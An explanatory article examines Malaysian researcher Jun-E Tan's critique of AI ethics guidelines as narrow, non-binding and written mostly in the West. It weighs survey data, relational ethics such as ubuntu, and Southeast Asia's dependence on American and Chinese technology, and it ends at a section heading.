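# Jun-E Tan's critique of Western-centred AI ethics and governance frameworks

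## Who is Jun-E Tan, and where did the frameworks she criticises come from?

Jun-E Tan is a Malaysian policy researcher who works on digital rights and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) in Southeast Asia. Since 2020 she has criticised the principles for ethical AI that companies, governments and international bodies publish. She argues that a small, privileged group of experts in richer countries wrote most of these lists, with little or no input from the people the technology affects, and that the lists reflect that group's concerns. The lists also have no legal force. Tan does not dispute that AI can bring large benefits, but she objects to how it is decided what the technology is for and who limits it.

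Tan set out her argument in *Imagining the AI We Want* (2020), an essay on what she calls "AI constitutionalism", the process by which societies set the values and principles that guide the design and use of AI. She criticises the existing discussion as narrow, technical and voluntary. She wants societies to treat AI as a means to goals they have already chosen, judge it by its effects on relationships and communities, and govern it through public institutions and wide participation rather than industry self-regulation.

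### Career and main texts

Khazanah Research Institute's profile of Jun-E Tan lists a bachelor's degree in information systems engineering from Universiti Tunku Abdul Rahman, a master's in public policy from the University of Malaya, and a doctorate in communication from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

She worked independently for some years. An early biography, the University of Cambridge's *Jun-E Tan*, lists her interests as sustainable development, human rights and digital communication, with a focus on how AI affects human rights in Southeast Asia. During this period she wrote for EngageMedia, a digital rights non-profit. Its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights in Southeast Asia*, collects her articles on AI as a weapon against civil and political rights, her three-part series on AI ethics, her two pieces on US-China rivalry, and her report on AI governance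 in the region, which draws on interviews with experts and academics. When that report was her latest work, the website New Mandala still described her as an independent researcher in Kuala Lumpur.

She later joined the Khazanah Research Institute (KRI), a Malaysian think tank, as a senior research associate. KRI notes on its commentaries that they do not represent its official views, so the short articles under her name express her own views.

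Her main texts are:

- December 2019: "Digital Rights in Southeast Asia: Conceptual Framework and Movement Building", in an open access book from SHAPE-SEA.
- November 2020: *Imagining the AI We Want: Towards a New AI Constitutionalism*.
- Independent years, for EngageMedia: the series *A critical view of AI ethics* and the report on AI governance in Southeast Asia.
- August 2024: *Algorithmic Management and Societal Relations*, a KRI discussion paper on platform workers in Southeast Asia.
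- January 2025: *AI Governance in Malaysia: Risks, Challenges and Pathways Forward*, a KRI report.
- October and November 2025: *AI Slop*, three KRI articles on how AI-generated content pollutes public communication.

Her KRI page also includes a report on digital health records and an article on cybersecurity, both from 2024, which the institute lists under colleagues' names.

### Guidelines, governance and safety

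AI ethics guidelines are published lists of principles for building and using AI, such as transparency and fairness. Lawyers call such documents soft law because they are meant to influence conduct but no court enforces them. Tan's essay mentions several prominent examples. One is the 2019 AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Another is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group that the European Commission appointed. According to *The generative AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students* (2026), these guidelines are built on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability", which roughly means that people can find out how a system reached its result. Google published its own principles in 2018 as a promise about its own behaviour.

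Governance is the wider term, covering every way people steer and limit AI, including laws, technical standards, institutions and voluntary rules. Tan borrows a World Economic Forum definition, which describes governance as "making decisions and exercising authority" to guide the behaviour of individuals and organisations. Guidelines are therefore one of many instruments of governance, and much of her complaint is that companies present them as sufficient.

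Researchers in the neighbouring field of AI safety work mainly on keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, reliable and under human control. They have little contact with AI ethics researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and finds that over 80% of collaborations are within one community or the other. Tan writes about ethics and governance, and her objections to guidelines do not automatically apply to technical safety research, which has its own authors and institutions.

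### The 2019 survey behind the critique

Tan relies mainly on *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019) for her facts about who writes guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, three researchers at ETH Zurich in Switzerland, wrote this review to find out whether the world was converging on a shared idea of ethical AI. They gathered 84 documents, 88% of which were released after 2016.

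Private companies issued 22.6% of the documents and government agencies 21.4%. Academic and research institutions issued 10.7%, intergovernmental or supranational organisations 9.5%, and non-profits and professional associations 8.3% each. More than a quarter of the documents addressed the issuer's own members or staff.

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or doing no harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Sustainability appeared in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in six. Jobin and colleagues warned that the documents used similar words but differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they bound and how to apply them. Some of the recommended measures also conflict. Larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with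 giving individuals more control over their data.

Where the documents came from matters most for Tan. The preprint of June 2019 attributes 20 to the United States and 14 to the United Kingdom, together two fifths of the total. Another 19 came from the European Union and its member states. No country in Africa, South America or Central Asia had issued one on its own. In the first part of EngageMedia's *A critical view of AI ethics*, Tan found only one entry from her own region, a discussion paper on AI and personal data by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission. She added that similar discussions were starting in other Southeast Asian countries, such as Thailand.

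Tan was not the first to worry about exclusion. Jobin and colleagues themselves wrote that richer countries were shaping the debate more than others, and that this risked neglecting local knowledge and cultural pluralism. In an interview for *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019), Jobin said, "The global south is missing in the landscape". According to the same article, some developing countries had taken part through international organisations, a form of influence that a count of national documents leaves out. Jobin and colleagues also searched only for texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, so their sample could not have included a guideline that existed only in Thai or Indonesian.

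### What later counts show

The 2019 figures are out of date, because the search closed in April of that year, near the height of a publishing boom, and many more documents have appeared since. In 2021, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, issued a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* with ten principles.

In the first update, a 2020 study for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena found little change. Soft law on AI still came mainly from Europe, North America and Asia, with few issuers in the Global South.

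Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), a team working mostly in Porto Alegre, Brazil, later carried out a much larger count. *Worldwide AI ethics* analysed 200 documents from 37 countries. Western Europe accounted for 31.5% of them and the United States and Canada for 34.5%, or about two thirds together. Intergovernmental bodies supplied roughly another 6%. The table compares some of their figures with the earlier ones.

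| Issuer | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Corrêa and colleagues, 200 documents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 (23.8%) | 58 (29%) |
| United Kingdom | 14 (16.7%) | 24 (12%) |
| Germany | 3 (3.6%) | 20 (10%) |
| Japan | 4 (4.8%) | 8 (4%) |
| China | 0 | 11 (5.5%) |
| India | 1 (1.2%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Latin America | 0 | 7 (3.5%) |
| Africa | 0 | 1 (0.5%) |

The largest change outside the West is that China now appears in the sample. Otherwise, the regional balance barely changed, even though the sample more than doubled. Corrêa and colleagues also found that 98% of the documents offered non-binding guidance. Even among government documents, only 18.7% proposed legally binding rules, so the lack of legal force that troubles Tan is not limited to corporate promises.

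It is harder to say how much of the regional gap is real and how much comes from the method. The Brazilian team could read English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. They started from two existing collections. A revised *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) noted that the larger one, AlgorithmWatch's inventory of 167 documents, listed none from Latin America, so the team's sample inherited some of its gaps. Research capacity does not explain the pattern either. In 2019 China published about 102,000 papers on AI and the United States about 74,000, yet American guidelines outnumber Chinese ones by five to one.

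Corrêa and colleagues suspected that they had looked for the wrong kind of document. Their data contain one African guideline, but 17 of the African Union's 55 member states already had privacy and data protection laws, and Mauritius had presented a national AI strategy. The counts support Tan's claim that Northern institutions wrote most of the guidelines, but they don't show that other countries had no rules or ideas of their own. A country that passes a data protection law without publishing AI guidelines may have done more of what she asks for.

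Scholarship on AI ethics, like the guidelines, is mostly Western. Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices 'marginalised in AI Ethics'* (2025) reports on a study by Abdullah Hasan Safir and colleagues of nearly 6,000 AI ethics publications from 1960 to 2024. Of the 50 leading institutions, 44 were in Europe or North America, four in Australia and two in Asia. Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa had none. The list includes universities and the research arms of companies such as Microsoft and IBM. Safir and colleagues argue that experts in the North maintain this imbalance by citing and working with each other, which confirms their standing.

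The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes accepted the imbalance but doubted the conclusion. He asked "in what domain has this ever been false?" about the finding that prestigious outlets seldom discuss non-Western countries, and he suspected that the people who write for such outlets overrate their power to define a new order. His first point is fair, because a skew found throughout academic publishing cannot be blamed on AI ethics. The second matters more for Tan, because her case depends on guidelines and their authors having some effect on how the technology reaches other people, which counting publications cannot establish.

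### The term "Global South"

All of these studies sort the world into North and South. The United Nations' trade and development body uses "Global South" for developing economies, which it counts as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia (except Israel, Japan and South Korea), and Oceania (except Australia and New Zealand). Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025), in *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, trace the phrase to the American activist Carl Oglesby, who used it in 1969 in an attack on the Vietnam War. It spread in the 1980s after the German politician Willy Brandt drew a line between rich and poor countries by income per head, and many writers came to prefer it to "Third World".

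Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed 20 AI ethics scholars and practitioners who work on global politics, and found four problems with the term "Global South". One problem is that it groups together countries with very different amounts of power. A South African participant pointed to China, which builds internet cables in Africa and sets terms there while presenting itself as a fellow member of the South. Another is that people use it as shorthand for backwardness in technology and regulation. An Ethiopian researcher described a panel whose moderator kept asking about AI rules "in Africa", as if more than 50 states had a single policy.

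The other two problems concern how people talk about technology. Listeners take "Global South" to imply that users there do not understand AI. One Brazilian recalled that after facial recognition led to wrongful arrests at a New Year celebration in Copacabana, commentators blamed Brazilian incompetence rather than the technology or the decision to give it to the police. The term also suggests that influence runs only from Northern sellers to Southern markets, although the North depends on Southern minerals and labour to build its systems.

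Even so, 18 of the 20 had used the term in their own published material. Several said that journals, conferences and funders in the United States expect it. The sample was small, highly educated and entirely English-speaking, as Radiya-Dixit and Christin acknowledge, so the findings reflect views in international AI ethics circles more than opinion in the countries concerned.

Tan had anticipated part of this in a footnote to her 2020 essay. There she cites the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun's view that oppressed and marginalised communities form "Souths" inside rich countries, while the privileged and powerful form "Norths" inside developing ones. A Brazilian participant in the later interviews made much the same point when he said that Black Brazilians' experience is often closer to that of lower castes in India than to that of São Paulo's white elite.

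The footnote makes the figures she relies on harder to interpret. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are in the Global South on the United Nations' list, but *AI Through Ethical Lenses* (2024), a study of eight guidelines on AI in healthcare, classifies both as high-income countries. The 2019 survey therefore contains three national documents from the South if the UN's list is used, but only India's if high-income countries are excluded. A count of countries also cannot show whether a government commission in Singapore represents the people whom AI affects in Southeast Asia or belongs to one of Tan's "Norths".

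Some activists and scholars have proposed "Majority World" instead, which stresses that most people live there. A few of the interviewees preferred it, but a South African participant had heard it mainly from scholars who had moved to the North. Radiya-Dixit and Christin think a new label would inherit the old stereotypes, and Stanford HAI's *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025) repeats their advice that policymakers name the region and the power structure they mean. Tan has usually focused on Southeast Asia and, since she joined KRI, on Malaysia.

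## Why does Tan think AI ethics guidelines fail, and what is Western about them?

Tan assesses the quality of AI ethics guidelines in her 2020 essay and, at greater length, in her three-part series for EngageMedia. She argues that the guidelines cover too little, that their drafters assume too much, and that companies can ignore or exploit them. She also argues that the moral philosophy behind them is only one of several available. Only this last criticism is specifically about the West, since the others would apply to a poor guideline from any country.

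### What the guidelines cover

Tan's evidence on what the guidelines contain comes mainly from Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Tübingen in Germany. His paper *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) compared 22 major guidelines, including those of the European Commission's expert group, the OECD, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Beijing AI Principles. He counted an issue only if a document gave it at least a paragraph, except in very short documents, where a brief mention was enough.

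| Issue | Guidelines covering it, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 18 |
| Fairness, non-discrimination, justice | 18 |
| Accountability | 17 |
| Transparency | 16 |
| Safety and cybersecurity | 16 |
| Common good, sustainability, well-being | 16 |
| Human oversight | 12 |
| Solidarity, inclusion, social cohesion | 11 |
| Future of employment, workers' rights | 9 |
| Diversity in the AI field | 7 |
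| Protection of whistleblowers | 3 |
| Cultural differences in ethical design | 2 |
| Hidden costs, such as data labelling, energy and resources | 2 |

Hagendorff noticed that the most popular values tend to be the ones engineers can express mathematically. For instance, a programmer can measure whether a lending system rejects one group more often than another, and large technology companies already offered software for such checks. Nobody has a comparable formula for how a technology affects social cohesion. Hardly any of the guidelines discussed political abuse such as automated propaganda and election fraud. Only the Montréal Declaration and a 2019 report by the research institute AI Now explicitly addressed democratic control of AI, and none of the guidelines mentioned that companies pay for much of the academic research in the field.

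Tan concludes that most writing on AI ethics focuses on "narrow technical problems and fixes". Hagendorff's counts only partly support this, because common good, sustainability and well-being appear as often as transparency, even though they are hard to calculate. However, he grouped the three under one heading, so a paragraph about benefiting humanity would count as much as one about emissions. Jobin and colleagues counted sustainability separately and found it far less often. The gap is clearest in how guidelines treat the environmental damage caused by AI itself. Several recommend using AI to help make society sustainable, but only the 2019 AI Now report acknowledged that making and running the technology may work against that goal.

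### Who decides, and whether to build at all

Tan then looks for the assumptions behind such lists. She relies on *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019) by Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, three researchers at North American universities and Microsoft. They studied seven public statements of values, including those of OpenAI, the police equipment company Axon and the Partnership on AI, an association of large technology firms. The sample also contained the Montréal Declaration and the Toronto Declaration, which human rights organisations drafted. The researchers looked for what the sociologist Gabriel Abend calls a "moral background", the assumptions people already share when they start to argue about right and wrong.

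Greene and colleagues found that the drafters kept ethical decisions mostly for technical experts and, to a lesser extent, lawyers. The Partnership on AI, for example, planned to engage "experts" separately from "other stakeholders", who ranged from individual users to companies buying AI. Greene and colleagues described this division as "Experts make AI happen, Other Stakeholders have AI happen to them." Being consulted did not necessarily give people power either. Axon set up an ethics board of police officials and AI researchers, but its chief executive made clear that the board could not veto the company's plans.

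The drafters also treated the arrival of AI as inevitable, which left only the question of how to build it well. Tan uses facial recognition as an example. Developers may try to reduce racial bias in the software without asking whether anyone should use it for mass surveillance. If they succeed, the system treats people more equally but also tracks them better. Greene and colleagues cite the technologist Nabil Hassein, who doubted that Black people would benefit from machines that could reliably identify them.

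Tan's summary that "not building" is not an option in these discussions slightly overstates the evidence. The Toronto Declaration told companies to consider not deploying a system when the risk of rights violations was too high, and the Partnership on AI opposed uses that would violate human rights or international conventions. Greene and colleagues record both, but regard the first as a mere gesture and the second as the Partnership's only firm limit. They also studied only seven statements, which they chose for their prominence, so their findings show how some influential organisations framed the subject up to May 2018, when the newest statement appeared.

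### What happens in practice

In EngageMedia's *Problems in putting principles into practice*, the second part of the series, Tan sets aside her broader hopes for ethical AI. She asks whether even the narrow principles, such as privacy and transparency, change what companies do. She begins with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who described five ways of being unethical while professing ethics. Three of them concern the guidelines directly:

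- Ethics shopping: a company picks from the many available principles those that fit what it already does, then uses them to justify its conduct.
- Ethics bluewashing: a company makes misleading claims or takes superficial measures in order to look more ethical than it is, as with "greenwashing" on the environment.
- Ethics lobbying: a company uses its ethical commitments as an argument for delaying, weakening or avoiding legislation.

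Floridi's other two, ethics dumping and ethics shirking, concern companies that behave worse in countries with weaker protections.

A well-meaning company would avoid all of these, but Tan doubts that a list of principles would help it much. She cites a 2018 experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, which she knows through Hagendorff's review. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers workplace dilemmas about issues such as user data collection, intellectual property and honesty to customers. Only some participants saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. According to Hagendorff, seeing the code made no significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, for either students or professionals. He describes the effectiveness of such codes as almost zero.

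The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The code covers computing in general, and a sample of 168 people could miss a small effect. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, and nobody faced a manager or a penalty. The experiment is good evidence that showing people a code does little by itself, but it did not test a code that an employer enforces.

Interviews help explain why principles have so little influence at work. Orr and Davis spoke to 21 AI practitioners in Australia, and Tan reports that most said they followed their company's code of ethics but could not recall its wording. The law, the organisation's norms, the client's wishes, and the available time and money already limited their work. They also thought that users, whose behaviour they could not predict, were partly responsible. Guidelines for developers therefore reach people who believe they have only partial control.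 Metcalf, Moss and boyd separately studied staff responsible for ethics in Silicon Valley and found that commercial logic came first. If a competitor can legally skip an ethical procedure, a company that keeps it bears a cost that the competitor avoids.

Tan points out a contradiction in how the industry uses ethics. Practitioners look to the law to learn what they may do, while lobbyists for large technology companies cite ethics guidelines as a reason to delay new laws. When this lobbying succeeds, it weakens the one constraint the companies' own engineers take seriously.

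Ethical pressure has sometimes worked. Hagendorff mentions that Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI project, after employees protested, though he adds that fear for the company's reputation may have played a part. Tan objects to self-regulation as a substitute for law but accepts it as a supplement. In EngageMedia's *Alternative ethical frameworks for AI*, the last part of the series, she agrees with Floridi that it can help where no law exists or where a law needs ethical interpretation. Her example is a company that improves conditions for gig workers before the law requires it.

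### Rationality and relationships

Tan also cites a philosophical criticism from Sabelo Mhlambi, who was then at Harvard. He argues that Western thought traditionally defines a person by the ability to reason, and that this definition is individualistic because each person can arrive at the truth alone. This definition let colonisers declare other peoples insufficiently rational and treat them as less than human. Mhlambi sees the same ideal in computing, where engineers have tried to build machines that match or surpass human reasoning.

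His alternative is ubuntu, a philosophy from southern Africa that treats a person as "a person through other persons". People become fully human by caring for others and improving the relationships they belong to, including those with the natural environment. The Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), a short notice of Mhlambi's paper, describes the harms of AI as violations of this relational idea of personhood. According to Tan, Mhlambi finds five ways in which automated decision systems can go wrong:

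- They exclude marginalised communities from their design.
- They worsen existing social and racial biases.
- They fail to recognise how people in a society depend on one another.
- They turn people's digital selves into commodities.
- They concentrate data and resources in the hands of a few, who can then harm everyone else.

Tan also draws on the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong to discuss Confucian ethics, in which people mature by fulfilling their duties within relationships such as parent and child or ruler and minister. Those duties can conflict, so a Confucian would not expect a fixed list of principles to settle a dilemma about technology. People would have to keep weighing the benefits and drawbacks as the technology changes their roles. Tan also cites Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota scholars who propose treating machines as kin, and mentions the Lakota practice of considering a decision's effects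 on seven generations.

Tan draws on these traditions for the second principle of her essay, a relational ethics that considers relationships and context as well as separate individuals. She lists subjects it would bring in, including collective privacy, hidden labour and the environmental harm of supplying AI. Collective privacy is at stake when, for example, one person agrees to share genetic data that also reveal something about relatives who did not agree. A rule based only on individual consent would allow this, whereas a relational approach would start by considering the family.

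Tan discusses these traditions briefly and says that one article cannot do them justice. She also combines two separate ideas, what people do to each other with machines and how people should treat the machines themselves. Mhlambi uses Ubuntu to discuss the first. The proposals for kinship concern the second, as does the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng's view that the safest AI would have a sense of self and could empathise with humans. Someone could accept everything Mhlambi writes about marginalised communities without believing that people owe anything to a computer.

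### Is Western philosophy to blame?

Nearly all of Tan's evidence on content, assumptions and practice comes from scholars at Western institutions criticising Western documents. She acknowledges that these studies look mostly at the West, but their objections also apply to guidelines from elsewhere. Hagendorff's sample included the Beijing AI Principles, which by his account also left out democratic control and AI's environmental harms. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, published its own guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* lists the guide's seven principles, including transparency, fairness, security, privacy and accountability, and notes that adoption is voluntary and that the guide has no enforcement mechanism. Companies in Southeast Asia could therefore also choose whichever principles suit them.

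If individualist philosophy had caused the omissions, Mhlambi's argument would make the criticism specific to the West. But Hagendorff attributes the same omissions to gender. He draws on the American psychologist Carol Gilligan, who contrasted an ethics of justice, based on rules and logic and more common among men, with an ethics of care, based on empathy and relationships. Women made up 41.7% of the named authors in his sample, but 31.3% when the four reports from AI Now, an organisation led mainly by women, are excluded. Those reports came closest to treating AI as part of a network of social and ecological relationships. Greene and colleagues offer a third explanation, that the statements resemble ordinary business ethics, perhaps because AI companies helped to write them.

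These causes are hard to separate by reviewing published documents, because most of the documents are Western, come from a male-dominated field and have links to industry. The AI Now reports are American but discuss much of what Tan finds missing, so a Western origin does not by itself prevent a guideline from addressing social relationships.

Western philosophy also contains more relational thought than Tan's contrast suggests, such as Gilligan's ethics of care. Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, gives other examples in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025), including Martha Nussbaum's proposal to extend moral concern to the flourishing of animals. Tan herself introduces ubuntu and Confucianism through virtue ethics, a branch of Western moral theory that focuses on character instead of rules. Her Indigenous examples come from peoples who live within the United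 States and Canada, so they fit her earlier remark that there are "Souths" inside rich countries better than they fit a division between Western and non-Western thought. None of her main examples is an Indigenous tradition from Southeast Asia, and she leaves open how such traditions might be used.

The philosophical step still adds to her case. Two of the faults Mhlambi identifies, exclusion and bias, are already familiar from guidelines on fairness. Two others, turning people into commodities and concentrating data in a few hands, concern the business model, which Greene and colleagues found that the drafters rarely examined. For someone who holds that a system is wrong when it damages relationships, these are ethical faults even if the software is accurate, explainable and fair to each individual. Ubuntu supports that conclusion, though a Western ethics of care could too.

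### Can ubuntu guide AI?

Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, acknowledges that Western bias in AI ethics is a common concern in the literature but doubts that ubuntu can correct it. He finds its content too general to guide anyone who builds or regulates AI. A developer who learns that a person is a person through others still does not know what to change in a design. Ubuntu's meaning also varies between places and has shifted over time, and even its advocates place it mainly in southern Africa. South Africa mentioned ubuntu in its interim constitution of 1993 but left it out of the current one.

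Yilma then examined the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's reflected anything like ubuntu, and it did so indirectly, by listing concepts such as people, the planet, peace and solidarity alongside the usual principles. He acknowledges that five strategies in English are a small sample for a continent.

His findings can also support Tan's complaint. The working group in Mauritius used policies from mostly OECD countries as its benchmark. Egypt wrote its charter on responsible AI partly to interpret guidelines from UNESCO, the OECD and the European Union, and Ghana planned to circulate the OECD's and UNESCO's guidelines. If governments start from international templates, the absence of ubuntu from their strategies may reflect how officials draft policy more than what people in those countries value. The charge of vagueness is also less damaging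 because Hagendorff found the same fault in the mainstream principles. The guidelines he read gave almost no technical detail on how to implement justice or transparency in an AI system. Engineers have since had years to turn "fairness" into measurements, but few people have tried to do the same for ubuntu.

A different defence of ubuntu avoids the problem of defining it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* points out that many governance models presuppose good infrastructure, strong regulators and a domestic AI industry. A country without them may need different rules whatever its philosophy. This argument is easier to check than a claim about Western personhood, and closer to the concern with context throughout Tan's essay.

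### Do Southeast Asian governments hold different values?

If existing frameworks expressed values foreign to Southeast Asia, the region's own policies should look different. Keith tested a similar idea in *Governance of artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia* (*Global Policy*, 2024). (Tan's report for EngageMedia has almost the same title but is a separate work.) He compared the AI policies of Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam with those of Australia and Singapore, which both belonged to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. Singapore was its only member from Southeast Asia. Keith used topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to occur together, and then read the policies to see which roles and instruments they emphasised.

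Keith found the policies largely compatible and their ethical content generally aligned. The main difference was that the partnership and its two members put more emphasis on ethics, while the four non-members put more on human capital, meaning the education and skills of their people. He therefore advised global bodies to talk less about ethics and more about training if they wanted Southeast Asian countries to join. He also named obstacles unrelated to values, including a restrictive membership process and too few translations.

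This counts against a strong claim that Western and Southeast Asian values conflict, but it is less of a problem for Tan's wider argument. Keith studied government documents, and the officials who write them may belong to what Tan calls the "Norths" within developing countries. She had already complained that governments used national AI strategies to promote research, talent and investment while committing to little on human rights. A preference for human capital over ethics fits that description. On this evidence, she disagrees as much with governments in her own region as with experts in the West.

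The policies also did not develop independently, so the agreement between them is weak evidence of shared values. Keith notes that the ASEAN guide names the OECD, UNESCO and European Union texts as influences. The Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank that compared voluntary frameworks in the region, found that several explicitly refer to the same sources. Indonesia's circular on AI ethics was an exception, since it focused mainly on the national context and referred to duties under existing Indonesian law.

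### Shared words and different meanings

The same difficulty affects global comparisons. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) examines a database of more than 100 frameworks from governments, companies and other bodies, including Chinese firms such as Baidu and Tencent. Younas found broad agreement on themes such as fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability, but he sees different moral traditions behind it. Fairness may mean equity in an ethics of individual rights, social harmony in Confucian thought, or divine justice in Islamic law. He interprets the agreement as a sign that cultures are creating ethics together, and mentions that many of the frameworks refer to or echo each other.

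Borrowing from powerful institutions would produce the same pattern. Younas relies on his own reading of the database's keywords. He suggests possible differences in what fairness means, but he doesn't show that, say, a Chinese framework and a European one would lead to different decisions about the same system. His work supports but does not prove the warning from Jobin and colleagues, which Tan repeats, that shared words can hide different meanings.

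Coeckelbergh gives a more concrete case from a critique by Rueda and colleagues. People have used "dignity" both to defend and to oppose robots that care for the elderly. One side can argue that a robot spares an old person embarrassment, and the other that it deprives them of human company. Both sides may come from the same country, so a disagreement over a shared word is not necessarily a disagreement between cultures. Coeckelbergh favours a common ethical baseline that societies reach through dialogue and may interpret differently. This is compatible with Tan's position, since she does not ask anyone to give up fairness or transparency.

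UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted a year after Tan's essay, does some of what she wanted. Six of the 24 experts who drafted it were African. One of its values is "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". According to Yilma, one of the drafters wrote that the group added this clause to reflect ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism. Yilma objects that the text does not explain how interconnectedness should affect any decision about AI.

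UNESCO's follow-up work is more specific. Governments can complete a "readiness assessment", a questionnaire meant to help them turn the Recommendation into policy. One question is whether they have considered the effect of AI on land and water use, which almost none of Hagendorff's 22 guidelines discussed. More than 70 countries had taken part by June 2025, according to The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025). The Recommendation addresses part of Tan's complaint about content, but it is soft law, so it does not oblige governments to act on problems they find through the questionnaire.

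## How do development needs, data extraction and foreign technology change the risks?

A country could write good AI rules and still be unable to apply them to a company on another continent. Tan addresses this problem in her work on Southeast Asia, where governments and businesses mostly buy AI instead of making it. In this work, she writes more about who owns the technology and who profits from it than about the philosophy behind ethics guidelines, and she gives China as much attention as the West.

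### How dependence works

Tan wrote two linked articles for EngageMedia on the rivalry between the United States and China. A version also appeared in The Diplomat in February 2022 as *What Does the US-China AI Rivalry Mean For Southeast Asia?* These and a 2023 article she wrote with her KRI colleague Rachel Gong explain how a country that imports AI can lose control over it.

Southeast Asia's dependence begins with buying most of its AI from the United States and China. When Tan wrote, the United States had the best hardware, research and talent, while China had huge amounts of data and strong political will. Nachiappan (2026), in *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific*, still describes the two countries as dominant.

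Leaving a supplier then becomes difficult. In EngageMedia's *Geopolitics of AI*, Tan describes the Digital Silk Road, the technology branch of China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. She cites the security scholar John Hemmings, who argues that China sells smart cities, ports, payment systems and communications networks in "bundles" that lock customers in. American platforms keep people because more users produce more data, which improves the service and attracts still more users. Gong and Tan (2023), in *Digital Governance*, mention the journalist Kashmir Hill, who tried in 2019 to live without Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft and found ordinary routines extremely difficult.

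Data flow mainly to the United States and China. Companies use them to predict and influence what people do, and governments may also get access. Tan mentions fears that Beijing could read the data of countries that buy Chinese infrastructure. She also cites PRISM, the American programme that collected emails, chats and photos from large technology firms. The evidence for PRISM is stronger because Edward Snowden's leaked files documented it, while the warnings about China's Digital Silk Road are mostly about what Beijing would be able to do.

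Small states have little bargaining power. Tan thinks the rivalry between the United States and China may help them for a while, because each side has a reason to offer better terms. In the longer run, she expects separate American and Chinese standards to weaken international cooperation, leaving small countries without the negotiating strength of a bloc. Gong and Tan add that firms may neglect harms in these countries. They cite whistleblowers who said that large technology companies gave low priority to countries outside the West, including one who said Facebook had ignored political manipulation around the world.

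"Western-centred" therefore describes only part of Tan's critique. In these articles she objects to concentrated power, whether American or Chinese, corporate or governmental. Her objection to Chinese power has become more relevant to AI since she wrote. According to DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026), Beijing increasingly uses the programme for AI cooperation with the Global South as well as for infrastructure.

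### Is this colonisation?

Some scholars call this relationship digital colonisation, comparing foreign control over a country's data and technology with colonial rule. The experts and academics Tan interviewed for *AI Governance in Southeast Asia* (2021) did not favour the term as a general description of the region. They agreed that dependence on the two superpowers might disadvantage Southeast Asians. But data protection laws in the region were weak or missing, so some expected local companies to exploit people's data in much the same way.

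One interviewee also opposed data localisation laws, which restrict the movement of data across borders. Keeping data in the country does not ensure that its holders will treat people better. The interviewee wanted individuals or communities, rather than nations, to have sovereignty over data.

The disagreement is partly about what "colonisation" means. In a footnote to EngageMedia's *What does the US-China AI rivalry mean for Southeast Asia?*, Tan explains that her interviewees usually took it to mean one country deliberately encroaching on another's sovereignty. The scholars she cites are concerned with vulnerable populations, wherever they live. In their sense, a Malaysian company could take part in colonising Malaysian workers. The point about local firms therefore doesn't refute these scholars, but it weakens the idea that a country can solve the problem by replacing foreign suppliers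 with its own.

The interviewees also thought that governments in the region could choose their technology and negotiate over it. Tan gives the example of Alibaba's projects in Malaysia. A 2020 study by Barry Naughton found that these projects had brought economic benefits despite worries about privacy and geopolitics. In 5G mobile networks, operators diversified their suppliers in 2020, after American restrictions on Chinese equipment. The largest suppliers were then Nokia, Ericsson, Huawei and ZTE, and no American company had a significant presence. Having four large suppliers from three countries puts buyers in a better position than a choice between two superpowers would. Tan concludes that the region most needs strong laws of its own, so that people do not have to rely on the goodwill of a technology's owner, whatever the owner's nationality.

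### Lower standards abroad

Two of Floridi's categories describe what companies may do where such laws are missing. In ethics dumping, an organisation does research abroad that would be unacceptable at home and then brings the results back. In ethics shirking, it makes less effort to behave ethically in places where it sees less to gain.

Tan's example of shirking is content moderation in the Philippines, where contractors remove disturbing material for platforms such as Facebook and YouTube under what she calls "paltry and toxic labour conditions". The example is less clear because, as she notes, this also happens in India and the United States. Evidence of shirking would have to compare pay, workload and psychological support across countries and show that the same company treats workers worse in Manila than in Texas, for example. The whistleblower reports that Gong and Tan cite come closer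 to showing this because they concern firms that treat countries unequally.

Tan writes in EngageMedia that she had "not found any obvious case study yet" of dumping in Southeast Asia. She thought, however, that a company could conceivably train facial recognition in Malaysia because the country's protection of personal data was weak.

### When the powerful firm is a local one
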